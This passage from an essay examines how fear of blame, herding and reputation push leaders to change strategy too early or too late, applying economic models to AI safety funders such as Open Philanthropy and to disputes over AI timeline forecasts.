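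Participants in the survey also rated the risk of corruption as a weaker reason to prefer relief than several other reasons. This counts against the idea that most Americans oppose prevention because they expect officials to steal the money. But in Gailmard and Patty's model, voters need only distrust the motives of the politicians who spend most on prevention, not oppose prevention itself. The survey gave participants no particular reason to distrust the imaginary governors.

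### Boards, donors and peers

None of this research studied foundations or charities, which have no voters. Their leaders do answer to boards, donors and colleagues in the same field, so some of the findings may still apply to them.

Hidden effort should be less of a problem where a board is attentive. A board of eight people can ask its director for a contingency plan and check whether anybody is working on it, which millions of voters can't do. Fox and Van Weelden's model fits better where a charity depends on many small donors. They may see an annual report that lists how many people it trained and how many papers it published, and a month spent preparing for a sudden jump in AI capabilities adds to neither number. The model also fits quiet preparation better than a public pivot. When 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI, people could see that it had changed course without having to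 infer it from results.

Suspicion of motives may carry over more fully, because donors can see a pivot without seeing the reasons for it. A charity that moves into AI safety may be responding to the evidence or to the greater funding available there. If careful leaders hold back for fear of this suspicion, opportunists will make up a larger share of those who move, and donors will have more reason for doubt. Publishing the reasons for a pivot helps only to the extent that an opportunist could not have written the same document. A charity that expected to lose donors by pivoting, and did lose them, is harder to accuse of chasing money.

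Voters reward direct payments, and grant recipients may react similarly. They know who paid them and will notice when the money stops. AI safety is also a small field in which grant-makers and researchers often know one another, so a leader who ends a programme can lose friends as well as approval. But researchers can't remove a funder the way voters can remove a politician. Many researchers also hope to apply for another grant and may keep their complaints private, so a foundation could hear less criticism of a change in strategy than a politician would.

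How much this matters depends on who can dismiss the leader or cut off the money. A foundation that spends one living donor's fortune in effect answers only to that donor. If the donor accepts that most early pivots will look wrong, the leader can weigh the actual harms of changing course or waiting and pay little attention to outside criticism. The same independence protects a leader who waits for no good reason. A charity that has to raise its budget every year is much closer to the position of an elected politician, because it may need the approval of people who spend a few minutes a year thinking about its strategy.

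Charity leaders could also be wrong about what their supporters want, as state legislators apparently are. A director might put off a pivot because they believe donors are attached to the old programme, when many of those donors would accept a change if they heard the argument for it. A charity can check this more easily than a legislator can. If ten donors provide most of the budget, the director can explain the odds to each of them, including the chance that the pivot proves premature, and ask whether they would keep giving if it did.

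## When does accountability lead people to raise the alarm?

Weighing expected blame leads some leaders to wait, but it can lead others to pivot too early. Suppose a leader cares only about blame, and expects blame of 1 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed catastrophe. Under the blame-weighted threshold from the previous section, that leader would pivot once the probability of short timelines passed 1/101, or about 0.01.

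If the real losses are still *E* = 10 and *L* = 100, the leader should pivot only when *p* is above about 0.09. At *p* = 0.05, the expected loss is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from pivoting and 0.05 × 100 = 5 from staying, so the leader should wait. But the expected blame is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from pivoting and 5 from staying, so a leader who considers only blame will pivot. A leader who also cares about the real losses will make this mistake only if they give a unit of blame more than about 1.1 times the weight of a unit of real loss.

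Tetlock and Mellers's *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* gives an example of a threshold near 1 per cent. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Vice President Dick Cheney allegedly held that even a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon was too much. Such a low threshold doesn't prove that anybody was avoiding blame, because it would be correct if missing the threat did 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. But a false alarm that leads to an invasion does great harm, so the ratio may have been much lower.

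### The missed attack and the missing weapons

Critics blamed US intelligence agencies for opposite errors within a few years. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, critics accused them of failing to "connect the dots" between scattered warnings. The agencies then judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. When nobody found any after the invasion, critics said the agencies had connected too many dots. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong".

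They explain it with signal detection theory, which describes how people make yes-or-no judgments from ambiguous evidence. Some real threats look harmless and some harmless situations look threatening, so analysts will make errors wherever they set their threshold for a warning. Lowering the threshold reduces missed threats but increases false alarms.

The table gives an invented example in which an agency's analysts assess 100 real threats and 1,000 harmless situations. Each missed threat counts as a loss of 100 and each false alarm as a loss of 10. The analysts' ability to tell threats from harmless situations is the same in the first three rows.

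| | Threats missed | False alarms | Total loss (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High threshold** | 50 | 23 | 5,200 |
| **Middle threshold** | 16 | 159 | 3,200 |
| **Low threshold** | 2 | 500 | 5,200 |
| **High threshold, better analysis** | 16 | 23 | 1,800 |

Suppose the agency starts at the middle threshold, which is the best one for these costs, and misses an attack. If critics count only missed threats, the agency can satisfy them by moving to the low threshold. It then catches 14 more threats but raises 341 more false alarms, and its total loss rises by about 2,000. After an embarrassing false alarm, different critics may push it to the high threshold, which is just as bad. Neither change makes its analysts better at recognising threats. With better analysis, the agency could miss only 16 threats while raising 23 false alarms instead of 159.

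Moving the threshold can still be the right response. An agency that began at the high threshold should lower it, and a missed attack might prompt it to check. Tetlock and Mellers accept that matching analysts' thresholds to what their organisation wants has value. But one missed attack is weak evidence that the threshold was too high, since this agency misses 16 threats in 100 even at the best threshold.

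The Iraq error was probably more than an overreaction to the 2001 failure. The two failures involved different kinds of questions, and later inquiries also raised concerns that politics had influenced the analysis. Some of the evidence came from an informant who had invented his story about mobile weapons laboratories. A higher threshold for raising the alarm might have kept the agencies from reaching their conclusion, but it would not have revealed that his story was false.

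In another of Tetlock and Mellers's examples, critics reversed their view of a single decision. After 2001, reformers wanted agencies to share more information, and they criticised the CIA for staying out of a shared network called SIPRNet. In 2010, an army private copied thousands of confidential documents from that network and passed them to WikiLeaks. Critics were now worried about leaks, and the CIA's decision to stay out looked wise.

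Fear of blame can also distort the probabilities that people report. Tetlock and Mellers describe an "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, in which an analyst justifies overstating a threat because underestimating an enemy would be much worse. But a foundation's pivot threshold already allows for the difference in harm. If a forecaster privately believes the chance of short timelines is 5 per cent but reports 15 per cent to be safe, the foundation will count the harm of a late pivot twice and will pivot even though the forecaster's private estimate is below its 9 per cent threshold.

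### Copying the first mover

Leaders can also move too early or too late because they follow others. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy another manager's investment and ignore good evidence of their own.

In their model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each is either able or not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Able managers receive informative private evidence, while the others receive noise. The second manager sees what the first decided. Everyone later learns whether the investment was profitable, and employers revise their opinions of both managers.

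The model assumes that able managers tend to make the same mistakes, because some events surprise everybody who is looking at the right evidence. Moreno de Barreda writes in *Reputational Herding* that smart managers "observe a piece of the same truth". Two managers who disagree are therefore unlikely to both be able. A manager's mistake may be bad luck if others made it too, but otherwise it makes the manager look incompetent.

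We can apply this to two funders deciding whether to pivot. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of being able, and that a pivot is equally likely to prove warranted or premature. An able funder's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, the other kind's is right half the time, and two able funders always see the same evidence. If each funder follows its own evidence, observers should later put the chance that the second funder is able at:

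| | Made the same choice as the first funder | Made the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Proved right** | 65% | 53% |
| **Proved wrong** | 46% | 13% |

If the first funder pivots and the second has evidence against pivoting, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, leaving even odds. If the second funder stays, it can expect observers to give it a 33 per cent chance of being able, the average of 53 and 13. If it copies the pivot, the average is about 56 per cent. Even if observers realise that it would have copied the first funder anyway, and so learn nothing from its choice, they still give it 50 per cent, so copying remains safer.

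Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that copying doesn't depend on able managers making the same mistakes. Suppose everyone initially thinks an investment slightly more likely to succeed than to fail. The first manager invests, which suggests that this manager had favourable evidence. The second manager has unfavourable evidence, but it only cancels out the first manager's, so success still seems slightly more likely. The second manager therefore invests too, because that offers the better chance of being proved right. The second manager's employers might prefer to stay out if a failure would cost them more than a success would earn.

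A wish to be proved right can delay a pivot for the same reason. A leader who cared only about being proved right would pivot only if the probability of short timelines were above 0.5, however large *L* was compared with *E*. At *p* = 0.2, this leader would stay and would probably be right about timelines, but staying is the wrong decision if *E* is 10 and *L* is 100.

These models predict that funders will move together, but not in which direction. If the largest funder keeps its strategy, smaller ones can do the same and share the blame if AI arrives early. Tetlock and Mellers summarise this thinking as "they can't fire all of us". If the largest funder pivots, the others have a reason to follow even when their own evidence is against it. Ten pivots in a row may then reflect the evidence of only one or two funders. A new organisation that needs grants has a similar reason to propose whatever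 the established funders have just endorsed.

### Bold newcomers and stubborn veterans

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, made a different prediction by following one manager over time. Managers who want to look like fast learners first exaggerate their own information and later become too reluctant to act on new information. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, explains that this happens because observers can't see how good a manager's information is, so they infer it from how much the manager's decisions change.

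Suppose, for example, that a standard forecast of AI's arrival has a typical error of 10 years. Good forecasters then receive evidence with a typical error of 5 years, and weaker ones receive evidence with an error of 10. If both groups update correctly, the good forecasters will typically move about 9 years from the standard forecast and the weaker ones about 7, because better evidence deserves more weight. A large first move is therefore a sign of ability, so forecasters who want to look able have a reason to exaggerate their first move.

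The pattern reverses when both groups receive a second piece of evidence as good as their first. The good forecasters are already fairly accurate and typically move only 3 years, while the weaker ones move 4 years. A large revision now suggests that the earlier forecast was poor, so forecasters have a reason to revise too little.

A new AI safety organisation would therefore be inclined to announce a striking forecast or strategy, since it has no earlier position to defend. An established one would be slow to change its position. It would react too little to fast progress if it was known for saying that AI was decades away, and too little to slow progress if it was known for urgent warnings, perhaps by insisting that it was wrong only about the date.

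Evidence on newcomers to fund management points the other way. Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, studied 453 managers of US share funds between 1992 and 1994. Younger managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs because of poor results. They were also more likely to lose their jobs if their mix of investments differed greatly from that of similar funds, even after allowing for results. They held more conventional portfolios than older managers.

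This doesn't directly contradict Prendergast and Stole, who studied how managers revise their own decisions, while Chevalier and Ellison measured how much managers differed from one another. But it suggests that newcomers are bold only when standing out is worth the risk. A young programme officer at a foundation has a job to lose and established colleagues to be compared with. The founders of a new campaign group may have neither, and they will fail anyway if nobody notices them.

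Veterans may also gain by changing their minds. In Li's model, the information of able experts can improve faster than that of mediocre experts, who are then more tempted to repeat their first opinion and hope it proves right. When a decision depends heavily on accurate advice, as Li suggests it does in wars and major economic reforms, changing one's mind can become a sign of ability. Observers of AI safety who know this would think better of an organisation that revised its forecast in response to new evidence. If they treat every revision as an admission of error, they will encourage organisations to stick to their old forecasts.

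Concern for reputation can also rush people into decisions that are hard to undo. *Investment Timing and Reputation* (Shahanaghi, 2024) models people who earn a reputation both for being right and for being quick. They may invest too early or too late, but reputation leads them to invest too early in projects that could lose a great deal. This is probably because a large possible loss makes it worth waiting for better evidence, while the person deciding is rewarded for speed. A foundation leader could similarly be too quick to close a programme that would take a decade to rebuild.

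### Does urgency pay?

Critics of AI safety groups often say that the groups gain money and attention by predicting that disaster will come soon. A journalist has more reason to cover a danger expected within three years than one expected within thirty, and a donor has more reason to give at once. *we need unhobbled donors* openly argues that if timelines are short, new funders may not be ready in time, and that existing donors lose much less by giving too early than by giving too late.

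Urgent warnings can win political attention. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 supported its campaign about extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. Some people had advised the group to concentrate on current issues instead. The result shows they were wrong to think lawmakers would not listen, but we don't know how many would have backed a milder campaign.

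In 2026, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), made one of the fullest recent arguments for more advocacy. He wrote that a catastrophe is plausibly only a few years away, and that governments could already adopt many useful safety measures but lack the political will. He cites an estimate that US AI governance work employs about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and thinks the ratio should be closer to one to one, or even three advocates for every researcher.

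CeSIA does the kind of work Segerie recommends, so it could benefit if funders agreed with him. He discloses this at the start and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He adds that his position could equally count as two years of data, because he has met many of the officials he describes.

How much to discount his argument depends on which part is in question. If he would have recommended more advocacy whether or not the field needed it, his recommendation is no evidence that the field needs it, though his reasons can still be good. Anyone can check the staffing estimate by counting researchers and advocates, although it came from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group with its own interest in the answer. His impression that officials rarely hear about catastrophic risk is harder to check, and the right ratio of researchers to advocates is harder still to determine. His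 interest matters most when he estimates that ratio, because the estimate depends most on his judgment.

People who expect powerful AI in 2060 seldom leave their jobs to campaign about it, so those who do campaign will tend to expect it soon. A survey of these advocates would overstate how urgent informed people think the problem is, even if every answer were honest.

The same discount applies to the other participants. AI companies profit when customers and investors believe that their products will soon be very powerful, and they can profit when governments believe that strict regulation is unnecessary. They also have better access to officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics (cited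 in Segerie). Sceptics who have spent years calling the danger exaggerated have reputations to protect, like the veterans in Prendergast and Stole's model. Nearly everyone who argues about AI has a financial or professional interest, so having one isn't enough to refute an argument.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether urgency attracts funding is mixed. The Center for AI Policy failed to find funding even though it was one of the few groups lobbying on AI safety in Washington. Segerie says he does not know the funders' reasons, but he has the impression that new research organisations find money more easily than new advocacy groups. Funders may see research as safer, because a failed project usually wastes only effort, while a failed campaign can turn politicians against the cause. If so, the same fear of causing visible harm by acting makes it harder for people raising the alarm to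 get funding.

Funders outside AI safety also seem slow to respond. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (2026) urges them to take fast AI progress more seriously, which suggests that they don't already move their money whenever timelines shorten.

These cases don't settle the matter, because advocacy is not the same as urgency, and a research group can also raise money by saying time is short. A better test would compare groups with similar records and different timelines, or follow the same groups as their forecasts changed. A large rise in funding over the next few years would be hard to interpret, since many people in the field expect big donations from Anthropic's founders and staff if the company sells shares to the public. Those donations would depend on the company's value as well as on anybody's warnings.

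### What tips leaders towards waiting or alarm

Leaders tend to avoid whichever error they expect people to see. A drug regulator can delay a useful medicine without any identifiable victims, while an intelligence agency that misses an attack faces named victims and an official inquiry. False alarms about attacks often go unnoticed, because when no attack comes, the warning may have been wrong or may have deterred the attackers. The error about Iraq's weapons became obvious only because the invasion allowed inspectors to search the country. A foundation that pivots early is more like a regulator that approves a harmful drug, since people can see what it closed. A government that ignored warnings before a major AI accident would be more like the agency that missed an attack.

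The audience also matters, and one organisation may face several. Donors who give to reduce the risk from AI may punish complacency, while officials may dismiss anyone who mentions extinction. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI. The submission named no specific risk because the groups feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign it, but had earlier removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional, which Segerie now considers a mistake.

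The most recent error can change what both audiences want. In late 2026, after a year in which AI progressed faster than most forecasts predicted, a leader is more likely to look foolish for having waited than for having moved too soon. Several quiet years could reverse that, and an AI disaster could reverse it again. New events should change a foundation's estimate of *p*, and sometimes of *E* and *L*. A foundation is repeating the cycle that Tetlock and Mellers describe if it becomes more willing to pivot after each disaster and less willing after each quiet year, even though its estimates stay the same.

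## How was a major funder judged for expanding AI safety work late?

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded AI safety since 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2016, Open Philanthropy published a probability for the arrival of powerful AI, and in 2025 its chief executive admitted that it had expanded part of its AI work too slowly. Critics and defenders have since argued about what went wrong, and their arguments show how people judge a late move once they notice it.

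### The forecast and the spending

In May 2016, the funder's co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced that the risks from advanced AI would become a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" roughly as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. He wrote that without that belief, AI would probably still have been one of the funder's causes, but a lower priority.

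In 2024, Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical research on making AI safe. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this rate of spending "too slow" and said the funder was now "playing catchup" (Berger, 2025). He explained that it had struggled to hire qualified senior staff, and that a search for an experienced outsider to run the programme had failed. Its earlier technical grants had also achieved less than it hoped. Berger thought it had then been slow to notice that progress in AI was changing how much such research could achieve.

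Long timelines are not among these reasons. A funder can expect powerful AI within ten years and still hold back because it has nobody to choose the grants, or because it thinks current models are too weak for useful experiments. The slow updating looks like an error of judgment. The failed search may only mean that suitable people were scarce, although a funder that had foreseen the need could have started looking sooner.

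Spending on technical safety then rose from $46 million in 2024 (the earlier "roughly $50 million") to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Technical safety grants more than tripled in a year when the funder's total giving grew by more than 50 per cent. Berger also wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. For several years he had half expected rapid progress to slow down, and each year it had continued. He added that extrapolating from past growth can also drive bubbles.

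Berger had worked mostly on global health and US policy, and was at first sceptical of the AI work. He became sole chief executive only shortly before 2025, so others were partly responsible for the slowness he admitted to, which probably made the admission easier. His admission is still better evidence than an outsider's complaint, because he could see what had held the funder back.

Hindsight can also make an old forecast look too good. Berger called the 2016 estimate "very prescient in hindsight", but "at least 10 per cent" is compatible with almost any outcome. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, someone who said 50 per cent will deserve more credit. The better defence is that the estimate was high enough to justify acting, since it just exceeds the 9 per cent threshold for pivoting in the original worked example.

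### Yudkowsky's charge

Berger had admitted to moving too slowly in a few programmes. In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a much broader accusation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). He argued that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had used bad reasoning to reach their AI timelines. He said they had then let those timelines control funding and promoted them at the expense of better views. He made similar complaints about their estimates of the risk, and asked readers to correct him if he was wrong.

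His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford it. She based the first estimate on several comparisons with biology, or "anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up and the computation all animal brains performed during evolution. Her central estimates for the anchors ranged from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations, a ten-trillion-fold difference.

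Yudkowsky recalled the funder's staff telling him that MIRI should expect funding decisions to start from views like Cotra's. He did not accept the published 10 per cent as a defence, and compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking steamship announcing a 10 per cent chance of the ship sinking as early as next week, just as others are trying to get people into the lifeboats.

MIRI had an interest in how Open Philanthropy distributed its money, so Yudkowsky was not a neutral critic. Some of his opponents were not neutral either, since they had worked for the funder or for groups it supported.

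### Did long timelines steer the money?

Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding, or had the funder's public backing, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. His post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where it attracted a long discussion. One defender, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, agreed that the organisation's median AI timeline in 2020 was about 30 years, but thought this had made little difference to technical grants, because people usually prefer to plan for AI arriving early, when they have more influence. Another commenter had the impression that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years.

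The defenders' best evidence is Karnofsky's 2016 statement that a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years was important to the priority he gave AI. He wrote it long before anybody knew how fast AI would improve, so he can't have revised his reasoning in hindsight to look better.

Yudkowsky replied that researchers can tell what a funder wants to hear. He argued that if its staff mostly expect AI to be far off and pay for papers just in case, they will tend to get papers that do more harm than good. The defender from the research centre remembered Open Philanthropy staff trying to prevent this, even refusing to tell grantees their own views. Both accounts could be true, because people who depend on a funder may guess its views even when its staff don't share them.

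The evidence about the funder's public position is less favourable. One commenter described a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this private. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, outsiders heard less about short timelines than insiders did.

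A later report by Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, implied shorter timelines than Cotra's. It came out two months after ChatGPT, too late for Yudkowsky's test. Someone who helped build its model replied that the basic argument was in place by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT appeared. This makes it unlikely that the funder changed its view only after the public did. But it also means insiders had the argument about a year before anyone outside could read it.

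Yudkowsky had accused effective altruists in Oxford of the same mistake. Ord answered with estimates he had collected in 2017 from staff of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people gave median dates for AGI of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with 2034 in the middle. These estimates are strong evidence against the charge as it applies to Oxford, but weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy. However, William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had the impression that people around the funder generally expected AI sooner than forecast in Cotra's report. MacAskill conceded that his own timelines in 2017 had been wrong.

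### Were the timelines wrong, and did it matter?

Titotal objected that nobody can yet call the forecasts bad, because neither AGI nor a catastrophe has happened. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast, or by 20 to 30 per cent a year. Barnett's median estimate for the arrival of such software was around 2045, so he still considered 2050 reasonable. Fast progress on mathematics and coding does not directly test a forecast about economic growth, although it makes 2050 look late.

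Yudkowsky's own dates are also untested. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky bet in 2017, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, which suggests a median of about 2028. The commenter admitted that both predictions were partly jokes. On this reading, Yudkowsky expected AI able to destroy humanity around 2028 to 2030, while Cotra's view implied about 2056. The commenter thought Yudkowsky would prove more accurate if such AI came before 2037, and Cotra if it came later.

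That dividing line depends on how we measure error. If we count the years by which each forecast misses, the halfway point is about 2042, which is more favorable to Yudkowsky. He rejected the comparison anyway, because his main answer to Cotra had been that neither of them knew. The commenter replied that somebody who repeatedly calls believers in 2050 fools is implying that AI will come much sooner. This seems fair, although a critic who names no date has less to answer for.

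Karnofsky led the funder's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. In his reply under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he wrote that he now put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50 per cent. In 2021, he had put it at 50 per cent by 2060. But he argued that a poor forecast need not lead to poor decisions. He had thought a 10 to 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 was "plenty to motivate urgent action", and he had spent a lot of time asking what the funder should do if it had only ten, five or three years.

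The threshold model supports part of this defence. A leader who should act on a forecast of 10 per cent should also act on one of 50 per cent, so correcting the forecast would not change the decision to act. The correction could still change how much to spend and how soon, which is what Berger's admission was about.

Karnofsky also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse. Many of them wanted more money for technical research and less effort on policy, and some wanted the funder to spend as fast as it could. He would not wish the funder had adopted more of their attitude even if AGI were a year away. Berger wished it had expanded technical research sooner. Both views could be right if good projects were scarce while Karnofsky was in charge and became common around 2023 or 2024. If good projects were already common in 2021, Karnofsky's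 defence is weaker.

### What could anyone have known?

AGI has not arrived, so the "outcome" here is the rapid progress that followed ChatGPT. The critics made some of their arguments before that progress and others only afterwards.

| Criticism | When critics made it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with biology cannot date the arrival of AI | 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* | Arguments available when Cotra wrote |
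| Cotra's model needs much lower estimates of the computation required | Before ChatGPT, by Kokotajlo | Different judgments about the same model |
| Technical research deserved more money in 2024 | March 2025, by Berger | What experiments on the newest models could achieve |
| The funder's forecasts suited its friends and donors | Publicly in December 2025, by Yudkowsky | Behaviour that insiders could have noticed earlier |
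| Cotra greatly underestimated progress in algorithms | In detail in 2026, by Scott Alexander | Partly on later research |

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, written largely as a dialogue, opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010. One of Yudkowsky's objections was that engineers need not build intelligence the way evolution did, so nature's use of computation may be a poor guide to theirs. He didn't say that Cotra's timelines were too long until he was pressed on the direction of her error. He deserves credit for making the criticism in advance, but it gave a funder no guidance on how to spend its money.

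Open Philanthropy's defenders can also cite evidence from before the outcome was known. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky wrote that he found the method useful even though he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. The blogger Scott Alexander compared both sides in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and joked that he had changed his mind by slightly more than zero. Cotra moved her median forecast earlier, to about 2040, in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

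Kokotajlo's forecast is an example of what somebody could conclude from the information available at the time. He praised Cotra's report as the best thing written on timelines, but argued that AI would need much less computation than she thought. In 2025, he recalled that he had put his own numbers into her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. He was relying on memory, but the criticisms he published before ChatGPT also implied an earlier date than hers. Yudkowsky concluded instead that if the same model can produce either 2030 or 2050, people's intuitions determine the date.

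In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Alexander judged that Cotra's premises had been impressively accurate but her conclusion was twenty years too late. His explanation, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, was that Cotra had predicted spending and the price of computing power well, but algorithms had improved by 200 per cent a year instead of the 30 per cent she assumed. Over five years, improvement of 30 per cent a year makes the same computing power about 3.7 times as effective, while 200 per cent a year makes it 243 times as effective.

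Some of that error was avoidable. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. But she assumed in her forecast that it would halve only every two to three and a half years. If she had used the study's rate, her five-year figure would have been about 13, which would have closed less than a third of the gap in orders of magnitude. Most of the remaining error became clear only when later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

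Cotra's forecast also looks much better when compared with the alternatives. In her 2020 report, she predicted that somebody would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) predicted in 2022 that the largest run would cost only $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. A funder that had relied on them would have been far less prepared.

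The claim that the funder's views suited its friends is harder to assess. Yudkowsky pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy invited people to challenge its views on AI. By his account, it gave all the prize money to entries arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. If staff had reasons to prefer reassuring arguments, their decision-making would be flawed regardless of how AI later developed. But a commenter replied that the funder had taken over the contest from a collapsed donor and apparently wasn't excited by the entries. One contest isn't enough to tell whether the judges were biased or the opposing entries were weak.

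Some people think that publishing Cotra's number did harm. In the discussion of *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, one commenter accepted that the method had some value in private but thought it was a mistake to publish an estimate with so many caveats. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Yudkowsky, thought the funder had helped everyone by opening its reasoning to criticism. Cotton-Barratt's view seems better to me on this evidence, because Kokotajlo could correct Cotra's numbers only after she had shared them.

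### What did the delay cost?

In 2025, Berger did not estimate how much harm the late expansion did, and the people who answered Yudkowsky argued mostly about forecasts. We can still work out what an estimate would require.

Suppose the funder could have spent as much on technical safety in 2024 as it did in 2025. It would have made another $111 million of grants. The loss is smaller than that, because the funder kept the money and can still spend it. Let *S* be the postponed spending, *r* the good that a dollar did in 2024 compared with a dollar a year later, and *i* the return on investing the money for that year. The loss, in the later year's dollars, is

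*S*(*r* − 1 − *i*).

If *i* is 5 per cent and a dollar in 2024 did one and a half times as much good, the delay cost the equivalent of about $50 million in grants. If a dollar did the same amount of good in both years, the funder gained about $6 million by waiting.

Even the direction of *r* is uncertain. Early research can guide later research, which makes an early dollar worth more. But Coefficient Giving reports that better AI had made safety experiments more practical by early 2025, and a researcher who started a year earlier would have had weaker models to study. The case for spending sooner is therefore strongest for projects that were already practical in 2024 and for those with results needed by a deadline. *S* may also be less than $111 million, because the funder lacked the staff to choose that many grants.

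Training programmes are probably the clearest case for starting early. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

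When a growing programme starts a year late, the field loses more people than the first cohort would have contained. For example, a programme that trains 5, 20, 50 and 100 people in its first four years will have trained 175 by the end of the fourth. If it starts a year late, it will have trained 75 by that date, a loss of 100. However, Berger chose MATS as an example after it had succeeded, and his wife now works there. Many small grants never grow like this, and some MATS alumni would have entered the field without it.

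A better estimate could start from the funder's more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025. Reviewers could ask which of those projects were possible a year earlier, whether anyone was available to run them, and what other work had to wait for their results. They would have to guess at some answers, but they would at least be working from a list of real projects.

### A late move that drew blame

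This case shows that people do not always overlook late changes of strategy. The chief executive admitted the delay in a public letter, and critics attacked the funder's record back to the mid-2010s. The harm from delay is usually hard to see, but this funder had left unusually good evidence. It had published its probability estimates and its spending, and many people in its small field remembered being ignored.

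The expansion also made the delay visible, because the earlier spending of $46 million looks low beside the $157 million that followed. If the funder had never expanded, its mistake would have been worse, but nobody could have made that comparison.

Even here, most of the blame fell on things the funder had done. Yudkowsky objected mainly to the forecasts it had published and the papers it had paid for, and Cotra's report gave him a date and a document to attack. Berger had also admitted that in recent years nobody at the funder had clearly been responsible for AI information security, which includes protecting models from theft. That gap played little part in the dispute, perhaps only because Yudkowsky had asked about timelines.

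The criticism has had no obvious effect on the funder's money. In March 2026, Good Ventures wanted to give faster, and Berger was planning to hire about 70 people. Perhaps the funder's main donors cared more about the work than about the argument, or agreed with Berger that the mistake was fixable. We can't know whether people would have been any less forgiving of expanding too early without a similar funder that made that mistake.

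## How have dated forecasts and abandoned projects been judged?

Critics accused Open Philanthropy of acting too late, but people who raise the alarm early risk being accused of acting too early, especially if they name a date. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. They published it on 3 April 2025 as their "best guess" and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

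### A year in the title

The authors' *mode*, the single year they thought most likely for AI to arrive, was 2027. Their *median*, the date by which they thought AI had an even chance of arriving, was different. A hypothetical forecast shows how far apart the two can be.

| Arrival of AGI | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| **Before 2027** | 5% | 5% |
| **2027** | 20% | 25% |
| **2028** | 15% | 40% |
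| **2029** | 10% | 50% |
| **2030 to 2034** | 20% | 70% |
| **2035 or later, or never** | 30% | 100% |

This forecaster's modal year for AGI is 2027, but their median is the end of 2029. They think there is a 75 per cent chance that 2027 will end without AGI, so that outcome would not surprise them, though it would look like a failed forecast to anyone who had read only the title.

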